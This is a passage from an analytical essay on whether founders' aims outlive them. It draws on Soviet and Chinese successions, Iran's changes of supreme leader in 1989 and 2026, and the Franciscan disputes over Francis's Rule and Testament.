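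His evidence for the Soviet Union is that the supposed Stalinists agreed with much of de-Stalinization. Molotov, whom historians usually describe as Khrushchev's main opponent on the question of Stalin, wrote after his defeat that he too had wanted the party to admit Stalin's mistakes, but he objected to the claim that Stalin had done nothing right. He had also supported most of the decisions to clear the names of purge victims, and those decisions did not speed up after he left. Khrushchev retreated within months of his 1956 speech against Stalin. The official statement that followed put Stalin's achievements first, and at the 1957 meeting people described Khrushchev as a defender of Stalin's memory. He removed Stalin's body from the mausoleum on Red Square in 1961, when he had no rivals left to defeat.

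Torigian finds broad agreement in China after Mao's death that the party had to change drastically to save the revolution, and he counts Hua among those who thought so. Deng later spread the story that Hua had opposed reform, because it justified replacing him. The draft on agriculture from the Central Committee's December 1978 meeting still forbade household farming, although histories often date the reforms to that meeting and credit them to Deng.

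The dates in the table agree with Torigian. Even Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, wanted to empty the camps, and he proposed the amnesty of March 1953. The men who soon had him shot wanted the same thing, so it seems unlikely that the choice of successor decided the matter. This weakens the idea that a succession changes a regime's aims by putting somebody with different beliefs in charge. But it supports another version of Caplan's claim, in which a leader's death matters because it removes his veto. The heirs had probably wanted some of these changes for years but could not make them, or even suggest them, while Stalin or Mao was alive. A leader who never died would have kept his veto, whatever the people around him thought.

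Torigian does not say that any leader would have done the same. Leaders in China disagreed about how far and how fast to go, and many were confused about the right path. Minxin Pei, a political scientist, puts more weight on the disagreement in Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026). Deng's main opponent in the 1980s was Chen Yun, another veteran of the revolution, who wanted to return to the planned economy of the 1950s without the madness of the Cultural Revolution. Deng wanted capitalism under one-party rule. Neither man won outright until the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, which discredited the model Chen's side had defended. Three weeks later Deng began a tour of southern China to demand faster reform, and the party rallied to him.

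Torigian distrusts this account of Chinese history as a struggle between two lines. He says officials mostly fell because they misjudged what the top leader wanted. On economic policy, Pei is more convincing, because Chen's programme was a real alternative. If it had won, China would have dropped the Cultural Revolution but kept central planning. The agreement among Mao's heirs can therefore explain the changes of 1977 and 1978, but the much larger change to a market economy depended more on who won, and also on an event in another country.

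### Changing course under a living leader

To support his claim that succession was the main source of ideological change, Caplan has to show that it changed ideology more than leaders did while in power. But both regimes had changed direction sharply under their founders.

Lenin's New Economic Policy is the best-known case. In 1917 his government let the peasants take the landlords' land. From 1918, during the civil war, it sent armed squads to seize their surplus grain, banned private trade and nationalised industry. By early 1921 harvests had collapsed, peasants were in revolt across several provinces, and the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had helped bring Lenin to power, rose against him. In March the party congress replaced the seizures with a fixed tax and let peasants sell what was left. Private shops soon reopened, and the state leased out small factories while keeping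 the banks, heavy industry and foreign trade. Less than four years after the revolution, Lenin had reversed its economic programme because it had failed. This is a counterexample to Caplan's view that communist governments responded to failure by becoming more radical.

Lenin died in January 1924, and his New Economic Policy lasted about four more years. Stalin defended it through most of the struggle to succeed Lenin. He turned against it after the state had trouble buying grain in the winter of 1927–28, and at the end of 1929 he began to force the peasants into collective farms. Caplan could call this reversal a delayed effect of Lenin's death, since Lenin might never have made it, but it was also a case of one leader changing his mind.

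Mao also reversed himself. His government gave land to poor peasants in the early 1950s but had taken nearly all of it into collective ownership by 1958. After two decades of hostility to the United States, he received President Nixon in Beijing in 1972.

A defender of Caplan can reply that only the means changed, and Lenin did describe his new policy as a retreat. But Deng also presented markets as a means of building socialism, and Torigian reports that he told an interviewer nobody could really say what socialism was. If a leader can redefine the aim as he goes, outsiders, and sometimes the leader himself, cannot easily tell a change of method from a change of purpose.

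Mao's behaviour in 1975 suggests a limit to what a living leader will undo. Torigian says that by then even Mao understood that the Cultural Revolution had been a disaster, and he asked Deng to repair the damage. Deng believed he was doing what Mao wanted, but Mao came to fear that the repairs were going too far and calling the Cultural Revolution itself into question. He dismissed Deng again in April 1976. Sixteen months later, Hua declared the Cultural Revolution over. Lenin could abandon grain seizures because he had not staked his reputation on them the way Mao had on the Cultural Revolution. We should therefore expect a ruler who never died to change his policies, perhaps often, but to protect the ones he was proudest of.

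### Leaders' deaths as a natural experiment

Stalin and Mao are famous partly because so much changed when they died, so they are a poor guide to how much a leader's death usually changes. *Do Leaders Matter* (Jones and Olken, 2005) uses a nearly complete set of deaths, whatever followed them. Of 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. The study excludes the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may be a sign that the country was already in trouble. Of the rest, 57 died of natural causes or in accidents when there was enough economic data to measure what happened next. Heart disease was the most common cause of death, and heart attacks don't depend on the state of the economy, so the timing of these changes of leader was close to random.

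For each death, Jones and Olken compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth jumps about from year to year anyway, so the two averages would differ even if leaders had no influence. If *σ*² is the variance of a country's yearly growth and *T* is the number of years on each side, chance alone gives the difference between the two averages a variance of 2*σ*²/*T*. Their test statistic compares the actual differences with that figure, averaged over all *Z* deaths:

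*J* = (1/*Z*) × Σ (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2*σ*²/*T*)

If leaders make no difference, *J* should be close to 1. In the countries studied, yearly growth had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the five-year averages before and after a leader's death would typically differ by √(2 × 36 ÷ 5), or 3.8 points, by chance. A turnaround of that size after one death is therefore weak evidence that the leader mattered.

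Across all the deaths, *J* was 1.31, which is more variation than chance would produce. Multiplying the excess of 0.31 by *σ*², dividing by *T* and taking the square root gives about 1.5. This means that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year, which is a large effect. Earlier growth did not predict when leaders died, and growth showed no unusual shift when the deaths were treated as if they had happened five or six years earlier.

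Democracies showed no detectable effect. Among autocrats, *J* was 1.62 and the effect of one standard deviation rose to 2.1 points. The effect was strong in autocracies without political parties, but autocracies with parties showed none.

That last result does not fit easily with China, one of the paper's own examples. Growth there averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after him, although China had one of the largest parties in the world. But by 1976 Mao had spent ten years purging and bypassing the party's officials, so the party could not restrain him. The test can also miss an effect when each leader resembles the last, as Jones and Olken point out. Parties might restrain their leaders or keep choosing similar ones. Either would help a regime keep its aims after a leader's death, and the data cannot be used to tell which is happening.

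Growth is also a poor measure of a leader's aims, since a new leader can want something quite different and run the economy just as well. Jones and Olken did look at some policies directly. Inflation shifted after the deaths of autocrats, the evidence on taxes, spending and trade was ambiguous, and they saw no unusual change in wars. The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero, so a death was about as likely to bring a worse economy as a better one. These results lend some support to the idea that succession unsettles policy in autocracies. They don't support Caplan's further view that later dictators are generally a big improvement, although he has killing in mind more than growth.

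### Why the party outlasts its leader

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the first chapter of their book *Revolution and Dictatorship*, that revolutionary regimes are unusually good at staying in power. They count a regime as revolutionary only if a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrew the old regime, the old state collapsed or changed fundamentally, and the new rulers tried to remake society by force. Only 20 of the 355 autocracies since 1900 qualify, including Russia, China, Cuba and Iran. Among revolutionary regimes, 71 percent survived for thirty years or more, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies, and in any given year they were about a fifth as likely to collapse. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, which covers all authoritarian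 regimes between 1900 and 2015.

Revolutionary regimes were also less than half as likely to collapse as other regimes with ruling parties, so having a ruling party does not explain the difference. Levitsky and Way trace the difference to the wars that revolutions start. Seventeen of the twenty revolutionary regimes faced a civil or foreign war. A few lost, like the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The survivors emerged with a united leadership, an army and police whose officers came from the revolution, and no rival organisations left in society.

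The percentages are rough because they rest on only twenty cases. A movement strong enough to win a revolution might also have lasted anyway, though the same pattern held after allowing for wealth, growth, oil and type of regime. Two Soviet episodes illustrate the cohesion of these regimes. Stalin bore much of the blame for the disaster of the German invasion in 1941, and days after it began he withdrew to his country house. When a few Politburo members came to see him, he seemed, by one account, to expect arrest, but they left him in charge. After Lenin fell ill, Leon Trotsky, the natural successor, pledged loyalty to a ruling group that had shut him out, because he feared that a split would help the revolution's enemies.

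Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that, among autocracies of every kind, the regime also usually survives a leader's natural death. They argue, in a passage quoted in *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), that a ruler who lasts until he dies leaves behind people who benefit from the status quo and have good reason to agree on a successor quickly, since they could lose their privileges if they split. Good Authority reports that coups took place in 6 percent of the years in which an autocrat died in office and in 32 percent of those in which one left in some other way. When a death brought down the regime, a new dictatorship followed in 70 percent of cases.

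None of this gives the heirs a reason to keep the dead leader's programme. Their salaries, their safety and often the meaning of their lives depend on the party's staying in power, and they can accept any policy that keeps it there. Loyalty to the party is a reason to drop old policies that endanger it. In Torigian's account, Hua gave up the leadership without a fight to spare the party, but he had already abandoned Mao's Cultural Revolution. The losers of 1957 also stayed loyal to the party. Molotov went to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan, and neither tried to start a rival party.

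The heirs' own interests may also explain which policies they abandoned first. Purges had threatened the leaders themselves, and the Soviet leadership gave them up within weeks of Stalin's death. Collective farming mainly hurt peasants, and it lasted as long as the Soviet Union did. China's leaders likewise ended the Cultural Revolution, which had wrecked the careers of most senior officials, several years before they allowed household farming across the country.

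This pattern also appears outside communist states. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied autocrats who had ruled for twenty years or more and left office after the Cold War. A year after they left, the same regime was still in power in 45 percent of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31 percent, and only 24 percent had become democracies. Yet repression tended to ease in the five years after the leader left, especially if he had ruled for a long time and kept power in his own hands. They suggest that some of this easing is a return to normal, because such rulers usually become more repressive towards the end.

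The easing can reverse, as it did when Brezhnev undid much of Khrushchev's liberalisation. Pei thinks China has seen a larger reversal. In his view, the heirs of Stalin and Mao stopped the mass terror and did without an all-powerful leader, but kept the institutions that had made both possible, including the party's control of the army, the police and the press. Xi Jinping could therefore use them again after he became party leader in 2012. He purged rivals through an anti-corruption campaign, tightened control of social media, had the party name him its "core" in 2016 and later cracked down on private business. Pei now considers China closer to totalitarian than to merely authoritarian rule. Torigian, who has written a biography of Xi's father, does not think Xi is reviving Maoism. Mao's officials persecuted the father, and Xi regards the Cultural Revolution as a complete disaster. Torigian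 thinks much of what Xi does, including the parts that remind people of Mao, is meant to prevent another one.

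## Revolutionary regimes: Iran in 1989 and 2026

Iran's revolution of 1979 overthrew a hereditary monarchy and put a cleric at the head of the state. The Islamic Republic, another of Levitsky and Way's revolutionary regimes, has replaced its supreme leader twice. Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder, died of natural causes in June 1989. An American and Israeli air strike killed his successor, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. The regime survived both deaths, but each time the clerics who chose the next leader abandoned part of Khomeini's teaching on who should hold the office.

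### The founding doctrine

Khomeini set out his doctrine of the guardianship of the jurist (*velayat-e faqih* in Persian) in 1970, in lectures he gave in exile in Iraq. Most Iranians are Twelver Shia Muslims, who believe that the last of twelve divinely appointed Imams went into hiding in the ninth century and will return. Most Shia scholars thought that until his return clerics should look after matters such as the property of orphans and leave government to others. Khomeini argued that Islamic law needs a government to enforce it and that a jurist, a leading expert in that law, should be in charge. In the same lectures he rejected monarchy and hereditary succession as contrary to Islam.

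The constitution of 1979 turned the doctrine into rules. The leader had to be a marja, a cleric of the highest rank. Several marjas can exist at once, and ordinary believers choose whose rulings to follow. If the people clearly recognised one marja as their leader, as they had Khomeini, he held the office. Otherwise the Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics elected by the public, would choose one marja or a council of three or five. Another body, the Guardian Council, decides which clerics may stand for the Assembly. The leader appoints the Council's members directly or indirectly, so he influences who will choose his successor.

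### Dropping the heir who fitted the rules

Hussein-Ali Montazeri met these requirements better than anyone except Khomeini. He had studied under Khomeini, chaired the assembly that drafted the constitution and become a marja. In 1985 the Assembly of Experts made him deputy leader and heir. In the summer of 1988 the authorities executed several thousand political prisoners, and Montazeri wrote to Khomeini to protest. Some of his letters reached the foreign press. In March 1989 Khomeini told him he was unfit to lead, and Montazeri resigned.

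Khomeini had taught that a leading Islamic jurist should govern, and he also wanted his policies to continue after him. By 1989 the jurist who best fitted that rule, Hossein Ali Montazeri, opposed the policies. Khomeini put the policies first, and in April he appointed a council to revise the constitution and told it that the leader need not be a marja, a cleric of the highest Shia rank.

Khomeini died on 3 June, before the council revising the constitution had finished, so the Assembly of Experts met the next morning under the old rules. Members voted 45 to 23 to have a single leader instead of a leadership council. Mohammad-Reza Golpaygani, a distinguished marja without political experience, received 14 votes. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, then told the meeting that Khomeini had privately called the president, Ali Khamenei, a suitable successor. In a recording leaked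 in 2018, Khamenei, a mid-ranking cleric, objects that the constitution does not qualify him and that many of the clerics in the room would not accept his word as a leader's. The Assembly elected him by 60 votes to 14, but only as acting leader, and the public did not learn for decades that the appointment was temporary.

In July, 97.6 percent of voters approved the new constitution. It lowered the scholarly requirement for the leader to enough learning to issue rulings on Islamic law. The Assembly confirmed Khamenei in August. Five years later the Society of Seminary Teachers of Qom, an influential clerical body, listed him as one of seven marjas.

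Khomeini had already changed the doctrine a great deal before anyone succeeded him, by beginning to put politics ahead of religious learning. In January 1988 he wrote that the needs of the Islamic state took precedence even over prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage to Mecca. He was rebuking Khamenei, who had said in a sermon that the government must stay within the limits of Islamic law.

### Strong enough to inherit, too weak to rebel

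Montazeri is one of many heirs whom a long-serving ruler named and then dropped. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015) ask in *Successor's Dillemma* when such a ruler will name an heir at all. They studied 169 dictators in 102 regimes between 1875 and 2011. Each had held power for more than ten years, and they ruled for 21 years on average.

In their model, the heir wins over a share *θ* of the ruler's supporters and the ruler keeps the rest, 1 − *θ*. The ruler also has an advantage *σ* because he already holds office. If the heir rebels, he wins when *θ* is greater than 1 − *θ* + *σ*, which is the same as

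*θ* > (1 + *σ*)/2

The advantage of office disappears when the ruler dies, so an heir with half the supporters is then sure to win. If that advantage, *σ*, is 0.2, an heir with between 50 and 60 percent of the supporters is strong enough to inherit but too weak to rebel. The heir can only guess at *σ*, so he may take too much power. He holds back only if the ruler can turn the public against him, as Mao did with his rivals in the Cultural Revolution. Otherwise he takes all the power he can, and the ruler, expecting that, names no successor.

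Li and colleagues report that their data support the model's predictions that rulers name heirs when they can remove them and that aggressive heirs are less likely to reach office. Some of the paper's history is careless. They write that Reza Shah of Iran lost power to his son in the 1970s, but Britain and the Soviet Union forced him out in 1941.

Iran fits the model fairly well. Khomeini had a huge popular following, so he could safely name an heir and then dismiss him with a letter. Ali Khamenei, who had no such following, never publicly named one.

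But Montazeri had disagreed with Khomeini, not tried to seize power. The model leaves out such disagreement because it assumes that the ruler's legacy survives if his heir holds on to power. Li and colleagues also count a succession as a success whenever the named heir takes office. Francisco Franco's succession in Spain would therefore count as a success, although Prince Juan Carlos, whom he named as his heir in 1969, took over in 1975 and soon made the country a democracy. Khomeini prevented a similar outcome by removing an heir who would probably have taken office and changed the regime's policies.

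### A son follows his father

The strike of February 2026 hit the leader's compound in Tehran, and Iranian state media confirmed Khamenei's death the next day. As the constitution required, a council of the president, the chief justice and one Guardian Council cleric took over. On 9 March the Assembly of Experts announced that it had chosen Khamenei's 56-year-old son, Mojtaba, as the new leader. He had never held a government post. According to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, he had worked in his father's office and was close to the leadership of the Revolutionary Guards, the powerful military force that answers to the supreme leader. When the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2019, it said that his father had delegated some of the leader's responsibilities to him.

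It is less certain how the Assembly reached its decision. *Iran’s new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again* (Azarmehr, 2026) cites the official count, in which 59 of the 88 members attended and 49 voted for Mojtaba. The first announcement had called the vote unanimous. Unnamed Iranian officials told American reporters that the Assembly first voted online on 3 March, and that some members objected because the constitution required them to meet in person. They also said members saw a will in which Ali Khamenei asked that nobody in his family succeed him. An exile broadcaster that opposes the regime reported that commanders of the Guards pressed members to vote for Mojtaba. Outsiders cannot check these accounts. If the story of the will is true, the Assembly went against Ali Khamenei’s wishes as well as the founder’s teaching.

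The war explains some of the haste. Bombs hit the Assembly's office in Qom on the day of the reported online vote, and Israel's defence minister said any successor would be a target.

### An unseen leader

Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since becoming supreme leader. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he missed the main funeral ceremonies for his father in July and did not even send a written message. Iranian officials have acknowledged that he was injured in an air strike, and cite security as the reason for his absence. Gulf News' *Unseen for nine months* reports that the authorities had released no new photographs or recordings of him by early December.

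Officially, Mojtaba Khamenei governs through written messages. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei* describes one from 26 November in which he told the Basij, a volunteer militia attached to the Guards, to expand across Iranian society. On 9 November President Masoud Pezeshkian said the leader had told officials to negotiate an end to the state of "neither war nor peace" with the United States. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows* explains that the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defence policy, needs the leader's approval before its decisions take effect. The Assembly could declare him unable to serve and bring back the temporary council, but it has not announced any such step.

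He probably does not make the decisions alone. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures leading the country. Pezeshkian has spoken of difficulty communicating with the leader. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, now runs the security council's staff and has put conservatives in charge of matters such as energy and food supply.

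*Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) reports that Israeli officials believe Mojtaba is alive but badly wounded. An unnamed former Iranian official told Perry that he cannot write, and that three officials drafted an early message in his name. Azarmehr, a critic of the regime, writes that a council of six men rules in Mojtaba's name, and suspects that the video of the Assembly's meeting is AI-generated. These claims are weak evidence, because Iran's enemies and opponents have an interest in making its leader look helpless. But the Iranian government could refute the worst of them with a short recording, and it has not released one.

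Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told Perry that Iran may become a military junta, or that Mojtaba may gradually gather power as his father, Ali Khamenei, did. The father's career is a reason not to judge too early, since in 1989 he thought he would be leader only on paper, and he then ruled for almost 37 years.

### What each handover kept

Both handovers preserved the regime, the office of supreme leader and the Assembly's formal right to fill it, but they preserved the founding aims less consistently.

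| Founding aim or rule | After 1989 | After 2026, up to December |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is a marja | Dropped from the constitution; clerics gave Khamenei the rank in 1994 | Clerics gave Mojtaba the rank after nine months in office |
| No hereditary rule | Kept: Khomeini's son did not succeed him | A son succeeded his father, by a vote |
| Clerics choose the leader | Kept | Kept in form, with reports of pressure from the Guards |
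| Islamic law governs the state | Kept, though the state's interests could override it | No announced change |
| Opposition to the United States and Israel | Kept | Kept in his messages, alongside an instruction to negotiate |

In 1979 a cleric had to be a marja to become leader, but Mojtaba Khamenei was recognised as a marja partly because he was already leader. On 2 December 2026, thirty-two years to the day after the Society of Seminary Teachers listed his father, Ali Khamenei, as a marja, its board declared that Mojtaba was one too. Gulf News reports that the board cited his long studies, his more than 25 years of teaching and the Assembly's choice of him as leader. Tehran Times' *Senior clerics endorse Ayatollah Khamenei as Marja* reports that three senior clerics had endorsed him a few days earlier. One of them said that believers would do better to follow him than another marja because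 it was useful to unite religious and political leadership. Other senior clerics remain free to disagree.

It is more debatable whether Iran has also given up its rejection of dynasties. Millennium Post's *Mojtaba Khamenei, presumed next supreme leader of Iran* says many Iranians see his succession as an ideological backslide. A defender could answer that a king's son needs no vote, while the Assembly did vote for Mojtaba, and that the constitution does not bar a leader's son. This is a fair reading of the rules, but Mojtaba had no public career to recommend him. He owed his influence, and probably his ties to the Guards, to years of work in his father's office, so it is hard to see how he could have become a candidate if he had been anyone else's son.

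His policies have so far resembled his father's. By June he had issued about a dozen messages, which Space War describes as repeating his father's confrontational ideology. His instruction to negotiate with Washington is not a clear break either, since Ali Khamenei had allowed the talks that led to the nuclear agreement of 2015. But nine months is a short time to judge by, since Khrushchev waited almost three years before he attacked Stalin.

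### When republics turn hereditary

Brownlee found that a ruler's son tends to inherit where no party has chosen leaders before, which is one explanation for 2026. A party gives its senior members a way to settle the succession and lets each of them hope for the top job. Without one, the son is the candidate everyone can identify, and he is likely to keep his father's men in their posts. Syria's elite rallied to Hafez al-Assad's son Bashar in June 2000. Within hours of Hafez's death, parliament lowered the minimum age for a president from 40 to 34, Bashar's age.

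Iran has had no ruling party since 1987, when Khomeini agreed to dissolve the Islamic Republican Party. That fits the hereditary succession of 2026, but Iran also had no ruling party in 1989, when the Assembly did not turn to Khomeini's son Ahmad. Many of the revolution's founders were still alive then and had reputations of their own, and Rafsanjani and Khamenei could each speak as a colleague of Khomeini. By 2026 most of the founders had died or lost their influence. The lack of a party seems to make hereditary succession possible, while the number of rivals with independent standing affects whether it happens.

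North Korea has gone furthest with hereditary succession. Kim Il Sung presented his son Kim Jong Il to a party congress in 1980 and died in 1994. Kim Jong Il died in 2011 and left power to his son Kim Jong Un, who was still in his twenties. Soviet occupation forces had put Kim Il Sung in charge, and he had purged his rivals, so North Korea's large communist party had little experience of choosing a leader. The case is therefore consistent with Brownlee's argument, despite the party's size.

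North Korea's regime rewrote its doctrine to suit the Kim family. A 1970 political dictionary condemned hereditary succession as a custom of exploiting societies, and the 1972 edition omitted the entry. In 2013 the party revised its code of loyalty to require that the Kim bloodline carry on the revolution. Iran has not gone that far, and a future Assembly of Experts could still choose a leader from another family without amending the constitution.

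Even hereditary succession in North Korea has not preserved all of Kim Il Sung's aims. He invaded South Korea in 1950 to unite the country under his rule, and his son built an arch in Pyongyang to celebrate the hope of reunification. At the end of 2023 his grandson, Kim Jong Un, declared reunification impossible, and within weeks he had the arch torn down.

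## Religious movements: the Franciscans and the Worldwide Church of God

Francis of Assisi, who founded an order of begging friars in the thirteenth century, and Herbert W. Armstrong, who founded an American sect in the twentieth, both tried to control what their movements did after they died. Francis left a text that he forbade anyone to explain, and Armstrong left a chain of command that he had taught his members to obey. In both movements, the next leaders gave up much of what the founder had asked for. A founder's aims might be expected to last longer in a religious movement than under a government, because most religious movements have to rely on belief, while a government can pay, protect or frighten people who no longer believe in it.

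### Weber on what follows a prophet

The standard account of such changes comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) distinguishes three grounds on which people accept a leader's right to command. Under legal authority, they obey rules, and they obey an official only as far as the rules give him power. Under traditional authority, they obey a person, such as a king, whose position custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority, they obey a prophet or a war hero because they think him exceptional and trust whatever he reveals, whether or not he really is exceptional. Weber's examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a swindler.

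A charismatic leader's helpers answer his call without ranks, salaries or written rules, and they live on gifts or plunder. Weber thought this arrangement could exist only at the beginning of a movement. Most followers eventually need to earn a living, and the helpers, who have given up the most, are the most eager for families and secure positions. If the movement is to last, it has to turn the founder's personal authority into offices, rules and regular pay, a process Weber called the routinization of charisma.

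The change usually becomes obvious when the founder disappears and somebody has to take his place. Weber listed six ways of finding that person:

| How the movement finds its new leader | Example |
|---|---|
| It looks for someone who shows certain signs | Tibetan monks search for the child in whom the Dalai Lama has been reborn |
| It consults an oracle or draws lots | By tradition, an oracle chose Saul as king of Israel |
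| The old leader names the new one | Roman magistrates named a dictator in an emergency |
| The leader's helpers choose, and the community accepts their choice | The clergy chose early bishops and popes |
| A relative inherits | Hereditary monarchies |
| A ritual passes the power on | Bishops ordain priests by laying hands on them |

Under all six, people come to obey the new leader partly because he got the position in the right way. He may have no exceptional qualities himself.

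Two of Weber's remarks suggest different answers to whether a leader who never died could prevent routinization. He wrote that routinization is not confined to the succession, because the harder task is to fit the leader's helpers into everyday economic life. A movement that grew would face that task under its founder too. But he also thought that a genuinely charismatic leader could refuse to set entry tests and training for his helpers, while a successor chosen by those helpers could not. On this view, an undying founder could hold routinization back for as long as his followers believed in him, though Weber expected a leader's charisma to fade if he kept failing to benefit them.

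### Francis writes a rule and then a testament

Francis, the son of a cloth merchant, gave up his property in about 1206 and began to live by begging and preaching. By the early 1220s several thousand friars had joined him. The Rule that Pope Honorius III confirmed for them in 1223 forbade them to own a house, a place or anything else, and to receive money directly or through somebody else. Monks also gave up private property, but their monasteries owned land, whereas Francis wanted the order itself to own nothing.

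Routinization started while Francis was alive. In 1220 Pope Honorius III ordered recruits to spend a year on trial before joining, which Weber counted as a sign of routinization, and Francis included the trial year in his Rule. Francis also handed leadership of the order to another friar that year. According to a summary on CapDox, a website of Capuchin Franciscan documents, Felice Accrocca found that the order was making new rules in Francis's last years although he had objected more than once. So Francis either lacked the power that Weber attributed to founders or had given up most of it when he gave up his office.

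Francis could still get his way in person. His early biographer, Thomas of Celano, writes that when Francis heard that people were calling a house in Bologna the friars' own, he ordered everyone out, including the sick. They returned only after Cardinal Ugolino, the bishop of Ostia and the order's protector, announced that the house belonged to him.

Francis of Assisi dictated *The Testament of St Francis* shortly before he died in October 1226. In it he recalled that his first companions had been content with one patched tunic each. He told the friars to refuse any church or dwelling that did not suit the poverty they had promised, and forbade them to ask the papal court for letters of privilege, even as protection from persecution. They were to read his words aloud whenever they read the Rule, adding nothing and leaving nothing out. He forbade anyone to add glosses, or explanatory notes,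 to either text. Medieval lawyers and theologians did much of their work by writing glosses.

The Testament had a legal weakness. Francis called it a reminder and insisted that it was not another rule, yet he gave strict commands in it. He also promised in it to obey the friar who now led the order, as a servant obeys his master.

### "An equal has no power over an equal"

The historian David Burr explains, in an introduction for the Medieval Sourcebook, that the growing order found the Testament an embarrassment. Friars could hardly preach and teach across Europe without the pope's protection, and the many new recruits needed learned men to tell them what the Rule required. In 1230 the order's leaders asked Pope Gregory IX whether the Testament was binding. Francis had named him in the Testament as the order's master and protector when he was still Cardinal Ugolino.

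Gregory IX replied in *Quo elongati* on 28 September 1230 that Francis's Testament did not bind the friars. Gregory reasoned that Francis could not impose a duty on all the friars without their consent, especially that of the ministers who ran the provinces. Francis also could not bind his successor as head of the order, because an equal has no power over an equal. Gregory added that he knew what Francis had intended, since they had been friends for years and he had been with him while Francis wrote the Rule.

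By the argument that equals cannot bind each other, almost no founder could bind his successors by orders alone, because each successor holds the same office and can order the opposite. The founder would need the support of an authority above the office. The Rule continued to bind the friars because a pope had confirmed it, while the Testament had only Francis's authority behind it. Other founders turned to the law instead, using deeds meant to bind every later manager.

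Having set the Testament aside, Gregory did what it forbade and explained the Rule point by point. The Rule barred the friars from taking money, even through an intermediary. If a merchant wanted to pay for a friary's blankets, Gregory let the friars point out a man to make the payment, and ruled that this man was the merchant's agent and not theirs, so the friars had received nothing. For other pressing needs, the agent could leave money with a "spiritual friend" of the friars, who would spend it as he thought best. Gregory treated property in the same way. The friars could not own anything, individually or together, but they could use books, equipment and other movable goods, and their houses still belonged to the previous owners. Ugolino had used the same device for the house in Bologna while Francis was alive, and Francis had accepted it.

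Some of Gregory's answers were strict. Friars had assumed that the Rule's ban on entering convents covered only the nuns of their own movement, but he extended it to all nuns. He also refused to let provincial ministers delegate the power to admit recruits. He seems to have wanted the friars to keep the Rule in a version that was practical for a large order. But after 1230 a friar could fully obey that version and still live in a well-stocked house.

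Accrocca calls *Quo elongati* a point of no return. Francis's death mattered to it because friars who disagreed about the Rule could no longer ask him what he had meant, and an old friend could claim to know his intentions without fear that Francis would contradict him. An exact copy of Francis could have answered the friars' questions in 1230, though they would still have had to decide whether to obey it.

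### From one papal ruling to the next

Later popes went on explaining the Rule, and they did not agree with one another.

| Year | Pope | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1245 | Innocent IV | The papacy owns what the friars use, unless the donor keeps it; agents may handle money for the friars' convenience as well as their needs |
| 1279 | Nicholas III | The papacy's ownership stands; Christ and the apostles also gave up all property; nobody may put a gloss on this ruling |
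| 1312 | Clement V | Friars must live sparingly in the ways the Rule names, and avoid large stores of food and costly churches |
| 1317 | John XXII | Superiors decide how poor the friars' clothes should be and whether to store grain and wine |
| 1322 | John XXII | The papacy gives up its ownership of most of the friars' goods |
| 1323 | John XXII | It is heresy to insist that Christ and the apostles owned nothing |

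Many friars thought Innocent's ruling went too far, and in the 1250s the order's general chapters declined to use the parts that were laxer than Gregory's. According to CapDox, the order was already quarrelling bitterly in Innocent's time. Nicholas III later wrote a long gloss on Francis and, as Francis had done, banned glosses on his own text.

The strictest friars, mostly in southern France and central Italy, became known as the Spirituals. They held that the vow of poverty required them to live poorly as well as own nothing, and many of them thought the Testament was binding. When John XXII ordered them in 1317 to obey their superiors, some refused because they believed no pope could command them to break the Rule. In May 1318 a Franciscan inquisitor had four of them burned at the stake in Marseille.

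John then fell out with the rest of the order. In 1322 its general chapter declared that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing, relying on a ruling by Nicholas III. John answered with a bull, which he began by asserting that a lawgiver may withdraw his own or his predecessors' laws once they do harm. Gregory had used the same idea to free the friars from Francis, and John used it to free himself from Nicholas's ruling.

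A Paris edition of 1699, the basis of a modern translation of Francis of Assisi's *Rule and Testament of Saint Francis*, contains both texts in full, with explanations by Popes Nicholas III and Clement V added. Francis had banned glosses in the Testament, but Franciscan constitutions of 1925, published by the Fraternity of the Holy Cross, order the friars to observe it and receive it as the first gloss on the Rule. Francis's words remained unaltered, but the authority to interpret them passed to ministers, theologians and popes. This is one reason some proposals for AI-run institutions include fresh AI judges to interpret the founding documents.

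The surviving text helped people who wanted to return to it. In 1368 Paoluccio Trinci took a few companions to a hermitage in Umbria to keep the Rule more strictly. His followers, the Observants, spread across Europe, and in 1517 Leo X separated them from the laxer friars and gave them the right to elect the head of the order. They never fully returned to the practice of 1226, since they accepted papal explanations of the Rule. Within ten years of the separation, friars who thought the Observants too comfortable had begun the Capuchin reform. The founding aim weakened and revived several times over three centuries, so neither "lasting loss" nor "lock-in" describes its history well.

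### Armstrong names a safe successor

Armstrong worked in advertising before he became a preacher. In 1926 he decided that Christians should worship on Saturday. He was a minister in a small Saturday-keeping church until it revoked his licence in 1937, and he built his own following through a radio programme and a free magazine, *The Plain Truth*. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Worldwide Church of God Timeline*, the magazine's circulation later passed six million. His church took the name Worldwide Church of God in 1968 and had its headquarters in Pasadena, California.

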